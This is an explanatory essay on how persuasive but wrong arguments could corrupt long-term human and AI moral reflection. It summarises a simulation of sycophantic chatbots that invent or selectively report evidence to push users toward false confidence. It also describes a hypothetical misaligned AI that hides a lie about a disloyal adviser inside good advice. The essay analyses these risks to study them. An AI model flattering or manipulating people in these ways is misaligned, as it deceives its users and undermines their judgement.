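Some philosophers hope that humanity will think about its goals for a long time, perhaps with help from advanced AI, before it does anything irreversible. Some AI safety researchers worry that people have adversarial examples too, including very persuasive arguments that are wrong. If so, a confident consensus after long reflection would be poor evidence that the answer was right.

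The worry applies even to well-meaning AIs. An AI that tries to find out what people most want may show them many options and hit on one that appeals to them for bad reasons. It could also sincerely reach mistaken ethical views and argue for them so well that everyone agrees. And if different people own powerful AIs, some will use them to change other people's values on purpose.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

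1. Some arguments and other messages lead people to wrong conclusions.
2. Careful reasoning doesn't reliably catch them.
3. Something will find them, whether an attacker or a process that happens to favour persuasive ideas.
4. The people and AIs who are reflecting will tend to fail together, so they won't correct one another.
5. A long reflection could therefore end with everyone confident of a wrong conclusion.

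### Can values be wrong?

An exploit has to lead to an answer that is wrong by an independent standard. Critics object that no such standard exists for a person's values, because those values are the standard by which the person judges things.

But many judgements about what to do depend on facts. Someone may give to a charity because its advertisements make them feel they are helping. If the charity achieves nothing, the donor has made a mistake by their own standard. A defender of the argument suggests that many ineffective charities resemble adversarial examples because they appeal to whatever part of the mind estimates how much good an action does.

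Values that don't depend on facts are harder to assess. On one popular view, what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after ideal reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning. This view requires someone to decide which kind of reflection counts as ideal. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, yet turns most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the book, but would say afterwards that it had helped them see more clearly. Asking people whether they endorse the process doesn't show whether it was ideal, because anything that can change their values can probably also change their opinion of how it happened.

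Another test is whether the same method could have instilled any conclusion at all. Flashing lights that could make viewers believe anything would clearly fail. But growing up somewhere makes people fond of that place, wherever it is, and few would call this manipulation. The novel passes, since it can only make people egoists, but it could still mislead them.

The order in which people meet ideas may also affect their judgements, as it did for the philosophers who judged the boxcar cases. Two careful people could read the same books in different orders and end up with different values. If there is no fact about which of them is right, neither has necessarily fallen for an exploit. The first premise is therefore most secure for mistakes about facts and for judgements that contradict each other.

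People may recognise these errors only years later, or only when someone else points them out. That may be soon enough if they can still change course, but it is too late if they have already used new technology to make their values permanent, as members of a religious or political movement might do to prove their loyalty. The possibility of late recognition answers critics who argue that nobody can solve the problem if people can never recognise the errors, and that people aren't really vulnerable if they can.

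### From altered pictures to bad arguments

In the short talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on the experiments with pairs of altered photographs, fears that AI will manipulate people with video, sound and text aimed at "my particular brain" and generated from a record of past online behaviour. The audience then voted on which of two altered copies of one picture looked more like a cat. Sohl-Dickstein estimated that about 50 percent more hands went up for the copy altered towards "cat" than for the one altered towards "truck". This was an informal show of hands, and the bias in the experiment itself was much smaller.

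The demonstration doesn't much support Sohl-Dickstein's fear of a strong effect on one person, because the pictures weren't fitted to anyone in the room and had a weak effect on many people. The macaque recordings are closer to that fear, since they used attacks fitted to one animal's neurons. But neither experiment led anyone to a wrong conclusion after careful thought.

Those who draw a close analogy between people and image classifiers think it should make us trust human judgement much less. On their view, people judge sensibly only within a small range of familiar situations and unreliably everywhere else, so their failures aren't limited to a few bugs that show up in rare cases.

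This is plausible for quick reactions to strange situations, but less so for explicit reasoning. The classifier fails on the altered panda even though the image is extremely close to an ordinary photograph. Human reasoning has worked well very far from the conditions in which it evolved, as the success of modern physics shows. People may also have no opinion about a very strange situation, in which case they have no judgement that could be wrong.

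People can also check intuition against reasoning and become suspicious when the two disagree. This fails if both are biased in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards the answer they want, or if someone is so sure of one that they ignore the other. Even people who notice the conflict may not know which to trust. Such checks protect most people from most swindlers and cult leaders, but nobody has tested them against a far more capable persuader.

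### What a search needs

An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target accepted an idea or did what the attacker wanted. A defender has no similar measure, because it is hard to distinguish manipulation from a useful, persuasive argument. People could protect themselves by refusing all outside messages, but then they would stop learning. Someone who is certain of their values may accept that loss, but people who are still unsure what is right need to keep learning, so those most open to moral argument are also the hardest to protect.

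The attacker also faces difficulties, because a search takes many tries, and people remember the failed ones and warn others. An AI with a billion users could partly avoid this problem by trying many arguments on some users and keeping the most successful ones for the rest. This works only if people share weaknesses, so that an argument that persuades one person is more likely to persuade another. The persuasion experiments suggest it would work to some extent, since the same message tends to move different groups in the same direction.

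The search doesn't have to be malicious. Suppose developers want an AI to be good at philosophy, so they ask professional philosophers to rate its arguments and train it to write more like the best-rated ones. The ratings will reward whatever convinces philosophers. Let Q be an argument's soundness and A its misleading appeal, and suppose that the rating is Q + A. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with made-up standard deviations of 1 and 3, the part of a high rating that comes from soundness is on average

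1² / (1² + 3²) = 1/10

The best-rated of 1,000 arguments would score about 10 points above average, with about 1 point coming from greater soundness and 9 from misleading appeal. Selection would therefore yield a sounder argument, but the gain would be much smaller than the philosophers think. If they were better judges, so that misleading appeal had a standard deviation of only 1/3, nine-tenths of the winner's advantage would come from soundness.

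Developers could also penalise the AI for convincing people of things that turn out to be false. That would work best where someone can prove a claim false, which is rarely possible in ethics.

### Ideas that spread without an attacker

Some mistakes arise without anyone searching for them. Researchers have discussed these using a thought experiment called HCH, in which a person has about two weeks to answer a question and can ask copies of themselves smaller questions. Those copies can consult further copies, and so on.

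An adversarial question would be a text that causes any copy who reads it to go wrong. It may be impossible to eliminate every such text, but the copies are unlikely to write one by accident. People have been writing to each other for thousands of years and have produced few. Keeping out anyone who is searching for such texts should therefore remove most of the danger. Some would remain, because an outsider could send in an innocent-looking message designed to make one copy write something harmful to the others.

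A self-reinforcing idea can spread without an outside attacker, because people who receive it tend to pass on something similar and small copying errors don't stop it. A gloomy mood, a funny joke or a way of framing a problem would spread well, and so would a conspiracy theory, since someone who hears a garbled version can fill in the gaps. A finely tuned pattern of flashing lights would spread badly, because a slight change could ruin its effect. Self-reinforcing ideas work through ordinary human psychology, so keeping attackers out doesn't stop them, but changing how people communicate might.

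With ideas like these, the chance of recovering from a mistake can matter more than the length of the reflection. Suppose that at each step a group with a sound view has a chance a of falling into a self-reinforcing mistake, and a group that has made the mistake has a chance b of getting out. In the long run, the share of time that the group spends in error is

a / (a + b)

If a is 1 percent and b is 20 percent, the group is wrong about 5 percent of the time. If b is only 0.1 percent, the group is wrong about 91 percent of the time, even though it is no more likely to fall into the mistake. If b is zero, the group will eventually get stuck for good, and the longer it reflects, the more likely it is that this has already happened.

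Conversations with flattering chatbots are a real example. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates, round by round, a user who updates probabilities perfectly and wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe.

1. The user states an opinion, giving each answer with the probability they currently assign to it.
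2. The chatbot collects two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of favouring the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A flattering one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user updates their beliefs.

The flattering chatbot doesn't favor either answer. Chandra and colleagues varied how often it flattered users, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how many users ever became 99 percent confident of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. When the chatbot always flattered, half did, because each user grew more confident in the opinion they first stated. Even flattery in a tenth of replies raised the rate significantly.

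These users wrongly believed that the chatbot was impartial. Others in the simulation knew that it might flatter them and tried to work out how often it did. They became convinced of the false answer much less often. But when the chatbot flattered in 10 to 50 percent of replies, they were still convinced more often than they would have been with an impartial chatbot. When it flattered more than that, they noticed and stopped trusting it. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence also helped, but it could still mislead people by choosing which truths to mention. For the users who knew about flattery, selective truth was more misleading than invented evidence, perhaps because it is harder to detect.

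Probability theory limits how often this can happen to someone who understands their source. Let p be the probability that a user initially gives to the false answer. If their model of the source is correct, the chance that they ever become confident of the false answer to degree c is at most

( p / (1 − p) ) · ( (1 − c) / c )

A user who starts at 50 percent confidence has at most about a 1 percent chance of becoming 99 percent confident of a falsehood, and at most about an 11 percent chance of becoming 90 percent confident of one, however long the conversation lasts. If the user doesn't know how often the chatbot flatters, these limits apply to the average risk over all the rates the user considers possible, and the risk at a particular rate can be higher.

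This is good news for reflective reasoners, but it assumes that the user understands how the source selects what it reports. A person is unlikely to understand a much more intelligent persuader that well. The user must also see everything that follows from the evidence, which nobody can do with a hard philosophical question.

### Five advisers

A group can protect its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose someone has five advisers, and a misleading argument fools each of them 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that the argument fools at least three of them is

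10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent

If they share the weakness completely, the argument fools all of them or none, so the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time.

The table gives the chance that the group ends up wrong if the advisers vote without talking. Discussion can raise or lower that chance, depending on what spreads.

| How the group decides | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
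|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 10% |
| Anyone who sees the error can convince the rest | 0.001% | 10% |
| Anyone who falls for the argument can convince the rest | 41% | 10% |

The second row fits mathematics, where one person who spots a faulty step can usually point it out to everyone. The third fits self-reinforcing ideas, where having different weaknesses makes the group more vulnerable because any one adviser can let such an idea in. A group that wants protection therefore needs a way to check claims as well as varied members.

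Most real groups share some weaknesses but not all. If the five advisers are all right or all wrong together in a fifth of cases and err independently in the rest, the majority is wrong about 2.7 percent of the time. Adding more advisers of the same sort reduces only the independent errors, so even with a thousand of them the majority would still be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

Advisers can also fail together without sharing an exploit. An attacker who knows five advisers well could send each a different message supporting the same false conclusion. The decision-maker would then hear five different reasons from five people, which would look like independent confirmation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a similar hypothetical scenario, in which an AI wants a politician to believe that a trusted adviser is disloyal. The AI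 hides this lie among a great deal of surprisingly good advice, and the politician also hears it from other sources. The scenario shows how an attacker could take advantage of people's habit of checking with one another.

### When everyone asks the same AI

Five advisers who consult the same AI before they vote have a common source of error, and so do five who consult different AIs that make similar mistakes. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that millions of people now talk to a handful of language models, which could make their beliefs more alike. It treats the direction of any effect as an open empirical question.

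Uniformity isn't always harmful. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one type, such as hiring or lending. They think critics are too quick to compare this to planting one variety of crop, which a single disease could wipe out. They also doubt that a single algorithm makes it more likely that the same people will miss out on opportunities everywhere.

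The advisers illustrate one reason for caution about the analogy. Sharing the weakness doesn't change the average number of advisers the argument fools, which is one half. So if each adviser were making a separate decision about their own life, sharing the weakness would not lead to more mistakes on average. A shared weakness matters more when the advisers make one decision together, and most when they can't undo that decision.

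*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for signs that people are already absorbing language models' errors. It used 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A large online community's forecasts moved towards the answers that the models gave, but movement towards the truth explained this shift. The remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero, but the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Ordinary users may be easier to influence.

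The same study compared people's and models' average errors across five subjects, such as technology and economics. Before ChatGPT's release, these errors had a correlation of 0.87, which the study takes as evidence that the models inherited human biases from their training text. If so, people who consult the models may hear their own mistakes repeated with more confidence. But the correlation is based on only five subjects and just missed statistical significance.

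### A superhuman reasoner trained on human text

Some people expect more capable models to outgrow such biases. In *Dialogue*, an online discussion about whether capable minds naturally discover the concept of goodness, one speaker suggests that this has already begun. In the speaker's view, leading models mirrored human values until, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, they came to understand what it means to be good. If that is right, a superhuman AI could notice moral errors that nearly all people make.

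*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more pessimistic. A language model learns to behave like a helpful character from human text, but that text contains no examples of real superintelligent AI. As the model becomes superintelligent, it has to extrapolate how the character would behave. People who reflect for a long time also extrapolate from their present values, but they generalise differently from the model, so they may end up with different values.

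A superhuman reasoner trained on human text might inherit some human weaknesses and develop new ones through extrapolation. Existing models share errors with one another and respond to some of the same persuasion techniques as people. The Go programs, which learned without human games, developed a weakness that people don't have.

One proposed solution is an AI that imitates careful human researchers as closely as possible. Its supporters argue that any idea that would trap the imitation would probably have trapped the researchers too. But a system made of many copies of one person, like HCH, has less variety than a research community. The copies also exchange short messages, while a researcher who returns to a problem the next day remembers far more than they could write down. Both differences could make a self-reinforcing mistake harder to escape. Imitating a group of people with different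 views would add variety, and giving the copies longer to study earlier work would help them recover some of what short messages leave out.

Another plan is to build AIs that defer to their users and protect those who care about getting philosophy right, until those users have solved the hard problems. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* holds that this would be hard to carry out without something going wrong, because people are difficult to protect from bad influences and everyone involved would face competitive pressure.

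An AI with different weaknesses from ours could be a valuable critic, but people would have to decide which of its criticisms to accept. In mathematics, they can ask for a proof and have a computer check every step. In ethics, they would have to rely partly on the same judgement the AI was trying to correct, and a sufficiently persuasive AI might convince them of a false correction as easily as a true one.
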